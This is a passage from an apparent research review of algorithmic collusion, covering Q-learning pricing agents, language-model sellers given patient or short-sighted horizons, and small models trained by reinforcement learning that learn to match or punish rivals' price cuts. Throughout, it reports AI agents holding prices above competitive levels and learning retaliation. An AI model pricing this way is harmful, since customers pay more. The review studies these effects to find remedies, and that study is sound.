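An early example is *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model* (Waltman and Kaymak, 2008), in which two to six firms repeatedly chose how much to produce. The market price was 40 minus their total output, and each unit cost 4 to make. Each run lasted a million periods, and the firms experimented constantly at first and almost never by the end. Some firms had no memory and learned only from current profit. Others remembered the previous period's outputs and had a δ of either 0 or 0.9. The table uses figures from Waltman's *Computational and Game-Theoretic Approaches for Modeling Bounded Rationality*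 and gives total output at the end of a run, averaged over 100 runs with a learning rate of 0.5. The monopoly output is 18 in every row, and lower output means higher prices.

| Firms | Competitive output | No memory | Memory, δ = 0 | Memory, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.0 | 20.8 | 20.8 | 19.6 |
| 3 | 27.0 | 21.5 | 22.9 | 21.5 |
| 4 | 28.8 | 22.1 | 24.1 | 23.8 |
| 5 | 30.0 | 22.2 | 24.4 | 23.6 |
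| 6 | 30.9 | 22.6 | 24.7 | 21.9 |

Short-sighted firms without memory restricted output more than far-sighted firms with memory only when there were four or five firms, a condition Calvano and colleagues leave out when they describe these results. With two firms, the far-sighted ones restricted output more, but removing both patience and memory only lowered the profit gain from 0.83 to 0.74.

### Why experiments can favour collusion

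Waltman explains the result with a simpler market in which two firms choose between two outputs. Suppose these are 12, the competitive output, and 10. Each firm earns 144 if both produce 12 and 160 if both produce 10. If they choose differently, the firm producing 12 earns 168 and the other earns 140. A firm therefore earns more by producing 12, whatever its rival produces. But a firm's table records what each output earned when the firm used it, and the rival's output may have been different each time.

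The firms also use Boltzmann exploration, which means they experiment less with an output the worse it looks. When both produce 10, their entries for 12 are usually about 144, which is 16 below the entry for 10. When both produce 12, the entry for 10 is only about 4 below the entry for 12. One experiment can end collusion and restarting it takes two at the same time, but restarting is still more likely because the gap between the entries is much smaller when the firms compete. With the rule's temperature set at 2, for example, the chance that at least one firm experiments when they collude is about 0.07% per period, while the chance that both experiment at once when they compete is 1.4%.

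*A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning* (Waltman and Kaymak, 2006) derives an exact condition for cooperation between memoryless agents in a prisoner's dilemma, assuming a learning rate of 1 and almost no exploration. Under Boltzmann exploration, the agents learn to cooperate if mutual cooperation beats mutual defection by more than twice the loss from cooperating alone. In the standard market with only two prices, 1.92 and 1.47, mutual cooperation beats mutual defection by 0.115, which is less than twice the loss (0.21), so these agents would compete. In Waltman's simulations, firms that experimented at a fixed rate also typically competed. Whether memoryless agents collude can therefore depend on how they explore, which is unrelated to patience or monitoring.

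### Learning only from the price charged

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, tested how prices depend on what agents learn from each round. Two sellers offer identical goods that cost 2 to supply. If the lower price is at most 10, customers buy one unit in total from the cheaper seller, or half from each if the prices are equal. The monopoly price is therefore 10, while the competitive prices are 2.03 and 2.13, the two lowest permitted prices above cost. The agents have a δ of 0 and no memory, which rules out threats. They do not experiment at random, but they try many prices before settling because their table entries start between 10 and 20, more than any price can earn.

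Some agents updated only the entry for the price they had charged, as Calvano and colleagues' agents do. Others also calculated what every other price would have earned against the rival's actual price, and updated all their entries. In 100 runs, every pair that updated all entries settled on 2.13 within about 105 periods. Pairs that updated one entry took up to 4,600 periods and settled at a median price of 8.34, with none below 5.06.

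An agent that updates one entry at a time can get stuck at a high price because its estimate for a lower price is too low. Suppose both sellers charge 8.39 and earn 3.19 each. Either could earn 6.28 by cutting its price to 8.28. But if an agent's entry for 8.28 fell to 3 earlier, when its rival charged less, it will not try that price again, so the entry stays wrong. Asker and colleagues prove that such agents can settle at any permitted price. With a δ of 0, agents that update every entry can settle only at a Nash equilibrium of the single round.

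Random experiments only partly solved the problem. When agents experimented during the first 10,000 periods, the median price ranged from 8.03 at the lowest rate of experimentation to 4.15 at the highest. At the highest rate, agents were still choosing 40% of their prices at random when the experiments stopped. Prices were lower when Asker and colleagues let agents assume that raising a price never increases sales, and correct any entries that contradicted this. These agents settled on prices between 2.03 and 3.84, even though they did not see their rival's price.

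Asker and colleagues also ran both kinds of agent with a δ of 0.95 and a memory of the last prices. They used fewer permitted prices in these runs, which raised the highest competitive price to 2.51. The median prices were:

| What the agents update | δ = 0, no memory | δ = 0.95, with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Only the price charged | 8.34 | 10.00 |
| Every price | 2.13 | 6.25 |

A short horizon produces competitive prices here only if the agents also learn from the prices they did not charge. To isolate the effect of δ, Asker and colleagues tested agents that updated one entry and had the same memory at both values of δ. The mean price was 9.83 at a δ of 0.95 and 8.73 at a δ of 0, so about 85% of the increase above the competitive price remained when δ was 0.

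### How two learners fall into step

Agents that keep experimenting may stop colluding and then start again at the same time. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2026) discusses a model of this by Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), who call it spontaneous coupling. In the model, two agents in a prisoner's dilemma alternate between both cooperating and both defecting.

The standard market with two prices shows how this can happen. Suppose both sellers have a δ of 0, no memory and a learning rate of 0.15, so each seller's table has only two entries, one for each price. Both have charged 1.92 for a long time, so the entry for 1.92 is 0.337. Each has occasionally tried 1.47 while its rival charged 1.92, which earned 0.368 and raised the entry for 1.47 to 0.334. In period 1, seller 1 tries 1.47 again. From period 2 onwards, each seller charges whichever price has the higher entry. The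 table shows the entries after each period.

| Period | Price charged by seller 1 / seller 2 | Seller 1's entries for 1.92 / 1.47 | Seller 2's entries for 1.92 / 1.47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.337 / 0.334 | 0.337 / 0.334 |
| 1 | 1.47 / 1.92 | 0.337 / 0.339 | 0.305 / 0.334 |
| 2 | 1.47 / 1.47 | 0.337 / 0.322 | 0.305 / 0.317 |
| 3 | 1.92 / 1.47 | 0.305 / 0.322 | 0.305 / 0.325 |
| 4 | 1.47 / 1.47 | 0.305 / 0.307 | 0.305 / 0.310 |
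| 5 | 1.47 / 1.47 | 0.305 / 0.294 | 0.305 / 0.297 |
| 6 | 1.92 / 1.92 | 0.310 / 0.294 | 0.310 / 0.297 |

Seller 1's experiment makes 1.47 look better to both sellers because it earns seller 1 a high profit and leaves seller 2 with only 0.118 from charging 1.92. In period 2, both charge 1.47 and earn 0.223, so both entries for 1.47 fall. Seller 1 returns to 1.92 in period 3, before seller 2 does, and earns only 0.118. Two more periods of competition push both entries for 1.47 below 0.305, and both sellers return to 1.92 in period 6.

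The sellers return to the high price because competing lowers only the entries for 1.47, while the entries for 1.92 still reflect earlier collusion. Neither seller is punishing the other. If experiments are rare, the sellers spend much more time at 1.92 than competing.

The cycle can also end in lasting competition. Each time a seller charges 1.92 while its rival charges 1.47, the seller's entry for 1.92 falls. Five such periods without a recovery would lower that entry from 0.337 to 0.215. This is less than the 0.223 the seller earns when both compete, so the seller would keep charging 1.47, and its rival would soon do the same.

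### How long memoryless collusion lasts

Xu and Zhao prove that collusion between memoryless agents eventually breaks down if the agents keep experimenting at a small, constant rate. The result holds for a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma and price competition with identical goods. As the rate of experimentation approaches zero, so does the long-run share of time the agents spend away from the competitive outcome. Experiments made one at a time can move the agents from any collusive outcome towards competition, but leaving the competitive outcome takes at least two experiments at once.

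The theorem does not cover agents that stop experimenting. Asker and colleagues found that such agents can stay at a high price forever. The theorem also excludes Boltzmann exploration, under which cooperation can last in some prisoner's dilemmas.

Even where collusion must eventually fail, it can last a very long time, because experiments can lead sellers to overvalue low prices. Suppose a memoryless seller in the standard market has a δ of 0.95, its best entry is 6.75 and its entry for charging 1.00, its cost, is 4.50. It tries 1.00 and earns nothing. The update rule still adds 0.95 × 6.75 = 6.41 for future profits, so at a learning rate of 0.15 the entry rises from 4.50 to 4.79. Such inflated entries shorten price wars. When undercutting brings a seller down to a low price, it earns less than the entry implied, so it abandons that price and both sellers return to higher ones. Each price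 war reduces the inflation, but further experiments restore it.

Xu and Zhao approximate this process by a random walk in which each experiment moves the agents one step towards competition, one step away or not at all. If competition is 20 steps away, and the chance of a step is 30% towards it and 20% away from it, their formula gives an average of about 180 experiments to reach competition. If the two chances are reversed, the average is about 99,500.

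A higher δ prolongs collusion in two ways:

- It lowers α(1 − δ), the weight on current profit, so competition is more steps away.
- It raises αδ, the weight on estimated future profit, so experiments inflate low-price entries more and steps away from competition become more likely.

In Xu and Zhao's simulations, the time to reach competition grew faster than exponentially as δ rose. Lowering the learning rate α has mixed effects, because it slows learning from profits but also reduces the inflation. At a δ of 0.75, lowering α first prolonged collusion, then shortened it sharply, and then prolonged it again. At a δ of 0.5 or 0.25, lowering α always prolonged collusion.

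In this model, a shorter horizon therefore helps limit collusion even when the agents make no threats, provided they keep experimenting. Banchio and Mantegazza's theory, which describes agents with a learning rate close to zero, instead predicts that δ does not affect how often agents cooperate. When Xu and Zhao simulated the same game with a learning rate of 0.05, lowering δ from 0.99 to 0.01 substantially reduced cooperation over much of the range of payoffs.

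Competition also returned much faster when Xu and Zhao stopped just one of the two agents from trying prices that would reduce its current profit. An operator who controls only one agent could impose this restriction, but would need to know which prices would reduce that agent's current profit.

### When less information raises prices

To learn from prices it did not charge, an agent must estimate what they would have earned. The most direct way is to combine its rivals' prices with a model of demand, so hiding those prices can make learning worse.

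*Algorithmic Collusion* (Hansen, Misra and Pai, 2021) studies sellers whose algorithms experiment with prices but ignore what their rivals charge. According to a summary by Asker and colleagues, these experiments can make customers seem less sensitive to price than they are, which leads sellers to charge more than the competitive price.

For example, suppose a seller in the standard market raises its price from 1.47 to 1.92. If its rival is already at 1.92 and stays there, the seller's sales fall by 53% and its profit falls from 0.368 to 0.337. If its rival happens to make the same increase at the same time, the seller's sales fall by only 23% and its profit rises from 0.223 to 0.337. A seller that ignores its rival's price would conclude from the second case that raising its own price is profitable. Calvano and colleagues mention a similar problem, which other researchers have called "collusion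 by mistake", in revenue-management programs that leave competitors out of their demand estimates.

Bidders in auctions can also collude, by keeping their bids low at the seller's expense. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) found that Q-learning bidders learned to compete in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, but kept bids low in first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid. Telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won made first-price auctions more competitive. Suppose an item is worth 1 to a bidder, who bids 0.20 and loses to a bid of 0.30. Without feedback, the bidder learns only that 0.20 earned nothing. If it knows the winning bid, it can calculate that bidding 0.31 would have earned 0.69.

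Researchers disagree about why bids stay low when winners pay their own bid. Banchio and Skrzypacz point to the incentive to outbid a rival by only one increment. Xu and Zhao find that the agents' experiments with much higher bids make the return to competition extremely slow.

More information does not always increase competition. Xu and Zhao cite Decarolis and colleagues (2023), who found that updating every entry reduced competition in second-price auctions with three unequal bidders. That game has several equilibria, so better learning may not lead to the most competitive one. Information about rivals can also help patient agents detect and punish price cuts.

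### Choosing a remedy

If prices remain high when every agent has a δ of 0, the shorter horizon has removed any enforced collusion, and what remains only looks like collusion. The agents then need a better way to learn. Asker and colleagues suggest giving them a model of demand and training them on price tests with small groups of customers. If the agents still have a high δ, a forced-cut audit can help show whether threats support their prices.

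Better learning is not enough to prevent high prices among patient agents. In Asker and colleagues' market, agents that updated every entry still settled at a median price of 6.25 when δ was 0.95. Some of this high pricing may have been seeming collusion, because the agents never observed what would have followed the prices they did not charge. When the researchers added random experiments, the median fell to 4.59.

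### Whether seeming collusion would survive in real markets

Calvano and colleagues argue that firms would quickly drop algorithms that optimise so badly, and that this apparent collusion is therefore unlikely to concern competition authorities. Den Boer and colleagues also stress that it is fragile. They cite a study by Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov in which more sophisticated algorithms moved to competitive prices, and they read Asker and colleagues' results as showing that "just a little more intelligence" can also lead to competitive prices.

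Asker and colleagues' results also suggest why a firm might keep a poor learner. When they paired an agent that updated one entry with an agent that updated all of them, both settled at a price of 2.13, where each firm earns 0.07 per period. Two poor learners reached an average price of 8.12, where each firm earns about 3.06. A firm therefore does not gain from being the only one to improve its algorithm, because doing so ends the seeming collusion. When products differ, the firm that improves its algorithm alone earns less, even though prices stay above the competitive level.

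This comparison includes only two kinds of algorithm and counts only profits after prices settled. The mixed pair took 950 periods to settle, and the better learner might have earned a lot by undercutting during that time. A firm that cared mainly about those early profits might still choose it. Calvano and colleagues' argument also assumes that firms would notice the failure. A firm earning 3.06 per period may have no reason to suspect that its algorithm is missing profitable price cuts.

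New competitors may be a greater threat to apparent collusion. Xu and Zhao discuss a model by Lambin in which a new seller arrives and starts experimenting after the established seller has stopped. Prices then become competitive. Xu and Zhao attribute this to the established seller's inflated entries, which keep falling without experiments to restore them.

Evidence from commercial use is limited. Asker and colleagues cite a study by Assad and colleagues (2020), which found that margins at German petrol stations rose by up to 38% around the time the stations appeared to adopt pricing algorithms. Firms rarely disclose how their pricing software works, and higher margins alone cannot show whether threats or poor learning caused the increase.

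## Language-model agents told to be patient or short-sighted

Several experiments have tested whether a horizon written into a prompt changes a language model's behaviour as theory predicts.

### Patient and short-sighted pairs

In the most direct test, Keppo and colleagues put two copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open-source reasoning model, in the standard market. Each round, the prompt gave each agent its cost, its discount factor, its latest pricing plan and the market history. It left out the demand formula, so the agents had to learn from their sales how customers responded to prices. A run ended when the two prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds in a row, or after 1,000 rounds. Each condition had ten runs.

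The researchers first checked that the model could do the task. Given the demand formula with unfamiliar parameters, the model came within 5% of the correct competitive price in 88 of 100 answers. When it was the only seller in a market and didn't have the formula, it came within 1% of the monopoly price after about 220 rounds.

They later repeated the main conditions with GPT-5-mini, a closed model from OpenAI, running each condition five times. The table gives average prices and how far they were from the competitive price of 1.47.

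| Pair | DeepSeek | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient (δ = 0.95) | 1.80 (+22%) | 2.31 (+57%) |
| Both short-sighted (δ = 0) | 1.47 (0%) | 1.05 (−29%) |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 (+10%) | 2.00 (+36%) |
| Both patient, one cannot see its rival's prices | 1.58 (+7%) | 2.09 (+42%) |

The first two DeepSeek results match the theory well. Patient pairs settled on prices not far below the monopoly price of 1.92 and often mentioned avoiding price wars in their written reasoning, while short-sighted pairs competed. The two conditions differed only in the stated discount factor, so that instruction must have caused the difference.

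Keppo and colleagues write that outcomes vary steadily with the discount factor, but they report only the values 0 and 0.95. Among Q-learning agents, collusion faded at discount factors well above the theoretical minimum, and two values are too few to show where it would fade among language-model agents. The experiment also included no forced price cuts, so it does not show whether threats supported the high prices. Runs with two patient agents ended after 195 rounds on average, so it is also unclear how long those prices would have lasted.

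### Limiting only one agent

In theory, one short-sighted seller is enough to end collusion, yet the mixed DeepSeek pairs still charged 10% more than the competitive price.

They could have done so without colluding. Suppose a patient seller has learned that its rival always picks the price that earns the most in the current round. If the patient seller charges 1.47, so does its rival, and each earns 0.223. If it charges 1.64, its rival charges about 1.55 and the patient seller earns 0.237, the most it can earn against this rival. The average price is then 8% above the competitive level, although neither seller has threatened the other.

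The agents behaved much like this. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient agent charged 1.65 and the short-sighted one 1.60. The short-sighted agent's best reply was 1.55, but the mistake cost it less than 1% of its profit. Most of the remaining 10% may therefore come from price leadership, in which one seller accepts a smaller share of sales to keep both prices up. Making the second agent short-sighted as well would remove the reason to lead.

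Hiding prices from one agent also seems to have worked differently than theory predicts. In the detailed run, the agent that couldn't see its rival's prices chose 1.60 early and kept it, citing the missing data as a reason for caution. The other agent tried raising its price, got no response and eventually settled at 1.55. The first agent could have inferred the undercutting from its own sales, and would have earned about 3% more by charging 1.51. Its high price only looked like collusion, because it came from inertia rather than fear of punishment.

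No condition hid prices from both agents. If neither agent could see prices, the two might compete, or each might stay near its opening price, which could be high. In one run with two patient agents, the opening prices were 5.00 and 1.80.

### GPT-5-mini reacts differently

Making one agent short-sighted or hiding its data had a much smaller effect on GPT-5-mini agents than on DeepSeek agents. A short-sighted partner removed about 55% of the price increase among DeepSeek agents and 37% among GPT-5-mini agents. Hiding one agent's data removed 68% of the increase for DeepSeek and 27% for GPT-5-mini. In both conditions, GPT-5-mini's prices stayed above the monopoly price. Its patient pairs charged so much that they earned little more than competing sellers would.

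The short-sighted pairs cut their prices almost to cost, although a seller maximising current profit would charge more. Against a rival charging 1.05, a seller could more than triple its profit in that round by raising its price to 1.33. In the mixed pairs, the short-sighted agent priced too high. A run could end early only if the two prices were within 5% of each other, so this agent must have been charging about 2.00, when its best price for the current round was about 1.69.

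GPT-5-mini therefore seems to have followed its rival's price instead of working out which price would earn the most. It may also associate short-term competition with the textbook market for identical goods, where the price falls to cost. Another test fits this explanation. When the researchers told agents to avoid collusion, without saying how, patient pairs charged 1.04, short-sighted pairs 1.03 and mixed pairs 1.05, so shortening the horizon had almost no further effect. But in this case, hiding the rival's prices from one agent raised the average to 1.44.

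Keppo and colleagues conclude that the second model preserves the qualitative pattern, and each effect does have the same direction. The size of the effects also matters to an operator. The instruction that produced competitive prices in one model produced prices near cost in the other, and it failed to restrain the second model when its rival was patient.

### Changing the number or type of sellers

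Keppo and colleagues also tested larger markets of patient DeepSeek agents. They report that prices were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five, and conclude that collusion fails with five. But they measured all three against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. With the same demand formula, more sellers mean a lower competitive price:

| Sellers | Reported price | Competitive price for that number | Difference |
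|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | +46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | +23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | +15% |

By this measure, four sellers raised prices about as much as two did, and five still priced well above the competitive level. The figure for five sellers may be too low, because it averages only the lowest price in the final round of each run. But adding sellers made it harder for the agents to agree on a price, since runs with five sellers never met the 5% condition.

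The effect of changing one of the two agents depended on its replacement. When a patient DeepSeek agent faced a trained Q-learning agent, prices never settled. The lowest price in the final round was on average 2% above the competitive level if the Q-learning agent had stopped learning and 8% above it if it was still learning. A smaller DeepSeek model was a more effective partner. The pair took more than twice as long to settle as two large models, but reached almost the same price.

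### Small changes in wording

Prompts affect prices even when they do not mention a horizon. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) placed pairs of GPT-4 agents in the standard market for 300 rounds. Every prompt made long-run profit the top priority. One version added a warning against actions that undermine profitability. Another encouraged aggressive experiments and reminded the agent that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales.

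Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level over 21 runs each. Prices averaged 1.69 with the second prompt and were higher with the first, sometimes above the monopoly price. The second prompt's reminder about undercutting gave the agents no new information, because agents with the first prompt made the same point when asked. When the researchers paired agents with different prompts, the agent with the first prompt charged more and earned less than its rival.

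The agents' written plans suggest that they kept prices high partly for fear of price wars. To test this, Fish and colleagues returned to early rounds of finished runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war and erased its other notes. The agent's next price rose by 0.039 on average, and fell by 0.038 when the sentence was about undercutting instead. Erasing the notes cannot explain changes in both directions, so the content of the plans did affect prices. The effect was modest compared with the 0.22 gap between the second prompt's average price and the competitive price.

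It is less clear that the agents fought the price wars they wrote about. When one agent changed its price, its rival moved in the same direction in the next round, by 10% of the change with the first prompt and 2% with the second. Fish and colleagues see this as consistent with reward and punishment. But by Tran and Yu's benchmark, a seller interested only in current profit would respond by 29% to 44%, so these responses are too weak to count as enforcement. They were measured from ordinary price movements, though, and a large cut might have provoked a stronger response. If not, the agents were avoiding a punishment that would never have come. Even then, telling them to be short-sighted could lower prices by making them worry less about the future.

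Fish and colleagues tried a mild instruction of this kind. They revised the second prompt to tell agents to pursue profit over many periods, adding that "profit received sooner is always preferred to profit received later". Over 12 runs, the average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 with the original prompt. The agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars. The researchers speculate that mentioning the future led the model to reason about it more, though the instruction was meant to reduce the future's importance.

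This is consistent with the DeepSeek result, because the instruction never told the agents to ignore later rounds. A seller with a δ of 0.95 also prefers earlier profit, but it is patient enough to hold the monopoly price. A vague preference for early profit may therefore have no effect, or may draw the agents' attention to retaliation.

GPT-5.2 also tends to charge high prices, as GPT-4 did. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues gave it the first prompt, with its reasoning effort set to high. Its average price was 1.79, almost the same as that of the patient DeepSeek pairs.

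### Telling agents how likely the game is to end

An experimenter can also leave an agent's objective alone and change the chance of another round. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which language models played each other and ten fixed strategies, such as grim trigger. The prompt stated the chance that the game would end after each round and asked the model to maximise its total score. With the payoffs they used, grim trigger can sustain cooperation if that chance is at most 50%. The more recent models cooperated at these rates:

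| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

In line with theory, Gemini cooperated less when the game was more likely to end, and its cooperation collapsed once the chance of ending passed the threshold. GPT-4o mini did the opposite. When the chance of ending rose from 10% to 25%, it became more likely to cooperate after its partner had exploited it (from 16% to 19%) and after it had exploited its partner (from 33% to 56%). In one explanation, it mentioned the 75% chance that the game would end but still chose to cooperate, because this might build trust if play continued.

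These rates come from a single tournament per condition, and the mix of opponents changed as successful strategies multiplied. In the tournament with a 75% chance of ending, GPT-4o mini was eliminated after two of the five phases, so its 96% is based on only 194 decisions. The difference from Gemini is still too large to dismiss easily.

Newer models seem less likely to cooperate when cooperation does not benefit them. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models in four games where individual and group interests conflict. All six always defected in one-round games, whether or not they used extended reasoning. A short horizon may therefore prevent cooperation more reliably in these models than in GPT-4o mini, at least in games this simple.

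### When partners change

When an agent's future rounds are with different partners, it can be punished for cheating only if those partners find out. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a donation game, in which a donor can pay a cost c to give another agent a larger benefit b. The donor becomes a recipient in the next round, and no pair meets twice.

If everyone sees who helped and refuses to help those who did not, a donor gives up c now to protect a benefit of b one round later, so helping is worthwhile if the discount factor δ is at least c/b. The same threshold applies if only the recipient sees the donor's choice but reports it truthfully to everyone. If nobody reports it, the only equilibrium is never to help, however patient the agents are.

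Zhu and colleagues found that language models did not all follow these incentives. In the endless game without reports, DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat and LLaMA 4 Maverick never helped, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite helped 8% of the time and GPT-4o mini 36%. Models built for reasoning followed the incentives more closely, withholding help when it could not benefit them and giving it when a good reputation made it worthwhile. Letting agents send public messages about one another consistently increased cooperation.

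Tewolde and colleagues got a less favourable result for reputation. They compared agents that kept the same partner with agents that met a new one each round and could see its past interactions. Cooperation fell sharply when partners changed, although in theory a detailed enough record can sustain it. Kasberger and colleagues saw a similar effect when they reshuffled Q-learning agents.

The two studies differ in what an agent learns about a new partner. In *CoopEval*, it sees a record of past play and must decide whether a defection was an offence or a justified punishment. In the donation game, agents also receive messages expressing approval or disapproval, which could help them agree on whom to punish. Zhu and colleagues found that simple good-or-bad signals could not fully replace such messages, which supports this explanation. Changing an agent's partners may therefore help control collusion,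 but less so if the agents can write assessments of each other.

### Differences between models

Models that receive the same long-run instruction can charge very different prices. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested the cheapest models from four providers in September 2026, at their lowest available reasoning setting. Four sellers competed for 200 rounds under the standard market's demand formula, which gives a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. Lee told every agent to maximise long-run profit, so the experiment did not test a short horizon. The table shows the last 50 rounds of markets in which all four sellers used the same model, with 20 runs per model.

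| Model | Average price | Profit gain | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |

In most runs, GPT-5 nano's prices drifted so far above the monopoly price that many customers bought nothing, so its negative profit gain does not mean that it competed hard. Its written plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay near rivals' prices. GPT-5-mini's short-sighted agents may have done much the same in the mixed pairs.

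Claude and Gemini agents charged high prices in large part because they started high. In every run, every Claude agent opened at 2.50 and every Gemini agent at 3.00. They cut their prices during the first 30 rounds and then almost stopped changing them. After that, when a rival newly undercut them, Claude lowered its price in the next round only 18% of the time and Gemini 22%. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the DeepSeek agents ended up charging about six cents less and earning more, and Lee found that such gaps persisted because the leader rarely retaliated. Enforcement therefore looks weak, and telling the agents to ignore the future might not lower these prices unless it also made them keep looking for a better price.

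The mix of models also matters. Two Claude and two Gemini sellers reached a profit gain of 0.92, more than either model achieved alone. With one seller from each of the four providers, the profit gain was 0.02, and half the runs ended near the competitive level. Two GPT-5 nano sellers were enough to keep prices from settling in most runs, whichever model the other two sellers used. Lee cautions that most of the individual effects of mixing models were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and that larger models may behave differently.

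## Training agents on short-term reward

Developers who train a model by reinforcement learning can set a credit window, which limits how long after an action a reward can still affect what the model learns from that action. This is a more direct control than a prompt, which can only be used to instruct the model to ignore the future.

### How training credits a price

Tran and Yu trained small language models in the standard market, using 16-period episodes in which δ set how much later profits counted towards a price's credit. Their main training method runs eight sessions in parallel and makes a price more likely if it earned more credit than the average across those sessions in the same period.

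Suppose the rival plays tit-for-tat, charging whatever the model charged in the previous period. Both sellers start at 1.92, and in one of the eight sessions the model charges 1.66 for one period and then returns to 1.92. If δ is 0, the cut receives a credit of 0.412 and the high price 0.337, so training makes the cut more likely. If δ is 0.9, the credit also includes 0.9 times what the model earns in the next period, which after the cut is only 0.201 because the rival charges 1.66. Over the two periods the cut receives 0.593 and the high price 0.641, so training makes the cut less likely.

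This can happen even with a short window. If developers counted two periods in full and nothing later, the high price would still receive more credit, 0.675 against 0.613. A model could therefore still avoid provoking this rival after developers shortened the window from 16 periods to two. Only a one-period window excludes the retaliation entirely.

A one-period window also prevents a model from learning to punish a rival, because punishment reduces profit now and raises it later only if the rival behaves better.

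### What the models learned

Most of Tran and Yu's runs used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model that typically charged about 8.60 before training. They trained it with a δ of 0.9 or 0 against one of three rivals:

- A copy of itself, which is called self-play.
- A program that played tit-for-tat, starting at the monopoly price.
- A cheater, which charged the monopoly price but cut it by 10–25% in about half of all periods. It stopped cheating for ten periods if the model answered with a price war, meaning a price at least 0.1 below both the cheater's price and the competitive one.

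They then paired each trained model with a copy of itself and audited the pair by forcing one of the two to cut its price by 10% in a cloned market. As a check, they also audited Q-learning agents of the kind Calvano and colleagues had studied. Those agents lowered their prices by 1.3 times the forced cut, and the audit correctly classified them as punishers.

The table shows the first run of each kind. The last column gives the cheat's gain or loss over nine periods, as a multiple of one period's competitive profit.

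| Rival in training | δ in training | Price when paired with a copy | Share of the cut that the copy followed | Gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of itself | 0.9 | 1.50 | 0% | −0.08 |
| Copy of itself | 0 | 1.47 | 3% | −0.19 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.9 | 2.00 | 0% | +0.39 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0 | 1.48 | 2% | −0.16 |
| Cheater | 0.9 | 2.00 | 100% | −0.18 |
| Cheater | 0 | 1.50 | 3% | −0.17 |

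With a δ of 0, the model ended up near the competitive price of 1.47 whichever rival it had trained against. The forced price cuts lost money at this δ too, but a seller already close to its best price loses by cutting it even if nobody responds, so these losses are not evidence of enforcement.

In self-play, the credit window made almost no difference. Both versions learned to add about 0.50 to their cost and ignore the other seller. They added about the same amount when Tran and Yu multiplied all costs and prices by ten, although the competitive markup was then 4.73, so they had learned to add a fixed number instead of learning a strategy. A model's copy never systematically undercuts it, so self-play did not teach the model to connect its price with its rival's.

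The reward window affected pricing when the training rival reacted to the model's prices. Against tit-for-tat, the model with a δ of 0.9 learned to hold the monopoly price in all three runs, while the short-sighted model undercut its rival until prices were competitive. The larger Qwen3-1.7B did not show this pattern, and prices set by copies of it drifted below the competitive level at both settings.

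Against the cheater, the models with a discount factor (δ) of 0.9 learned to copy its last price, so they also matched price cuts when paired with copies of themselves. These pairs held high prices in seven of nine runs, and in the other two their prices fell to about cost or below. In four of the seven high-price runs, the pair enforced the high price, meaning that a 10% cut lost money. With only nine runs, the true share that produce enforcement could be anywhere from 14% to 79%.

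The enforcement was weak even where it existed. A seller that cuts its price by 10% from 2.00 gains about 0.40 of a period's competitive profit, then loses about 0.43 if the rival copies the cut in the next period. If the two sellers take turns charging the lower price, the cut loses money only when the discount factor δ is above 0.91. Cuts of up to 5% were profitable even when the rival matched them, because 2.00 is above the monopoly price.

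Without help, no language model learned to respond to cheating with a price war, although doing so would have earned 5% more than matching the cheater's price cuts. In each run, the model tried a price war in only 5 to 23 of its roughly 40,000 responses to cheating. Matching was much easier to discover because the prompt showed the rival's last price.

Tran and Yu then replaced one in ten of the model's answers with a price war and credited the model as if it had chosen the war itself. With a δ of 0.9, the model learned to start price wars in all four runs, and by the end it chose one in 30–58% of its own answers to cheating. With a δ of 0, the forced wars had no effect, and the model settled at the competitive price within 25 rounds of training.

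This is the clearest evidence that a short window stops a model from learning to punish, because it rules out the explanation that the model never tried punishing. The comparison is still imperfect, because the short-sighted model soon undercut the cheater so often that the cheater stopped cheating and left the model little to punish. The pricing experiments also compare only δ = 0.9 and δ = 0, so a developer cannot tell from them how far δ must fall.

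### The same price from different agents

The model trained against tit-for-tat and the model trained against the cheater each charged 2.00 when paired with a copy of itself, and they earned about the same profit. The first had learned to be deterred, while the second had learned a response that could deter others. Neither pair changed its prices in normal play, so an observer could not have told them apart from a record of the market.

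Tran and Yu put a tit-for-tat-trained seller and a cheater-trained seller in the same market. When they forced the tit-for-tat-trained seller to cut its price, the other matched the full cut, and the seller that cut first lost 0.49 of a period's competitive profit. When they forced the cheater-trained seller to cut, the other did not respond, and the seller that cut gained 0.40 of a period's competitive profit.

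Two deterred agents appear to collude, although neither faces a threat of punishment for undercutting in the market where they now operate. Either could profit by undercutting, but neither does because a rival that no longer exists punished them for it in training. A shorter credit window during training would have prevented the problem, but telling the agents about a shorter horizon now might have no effect.

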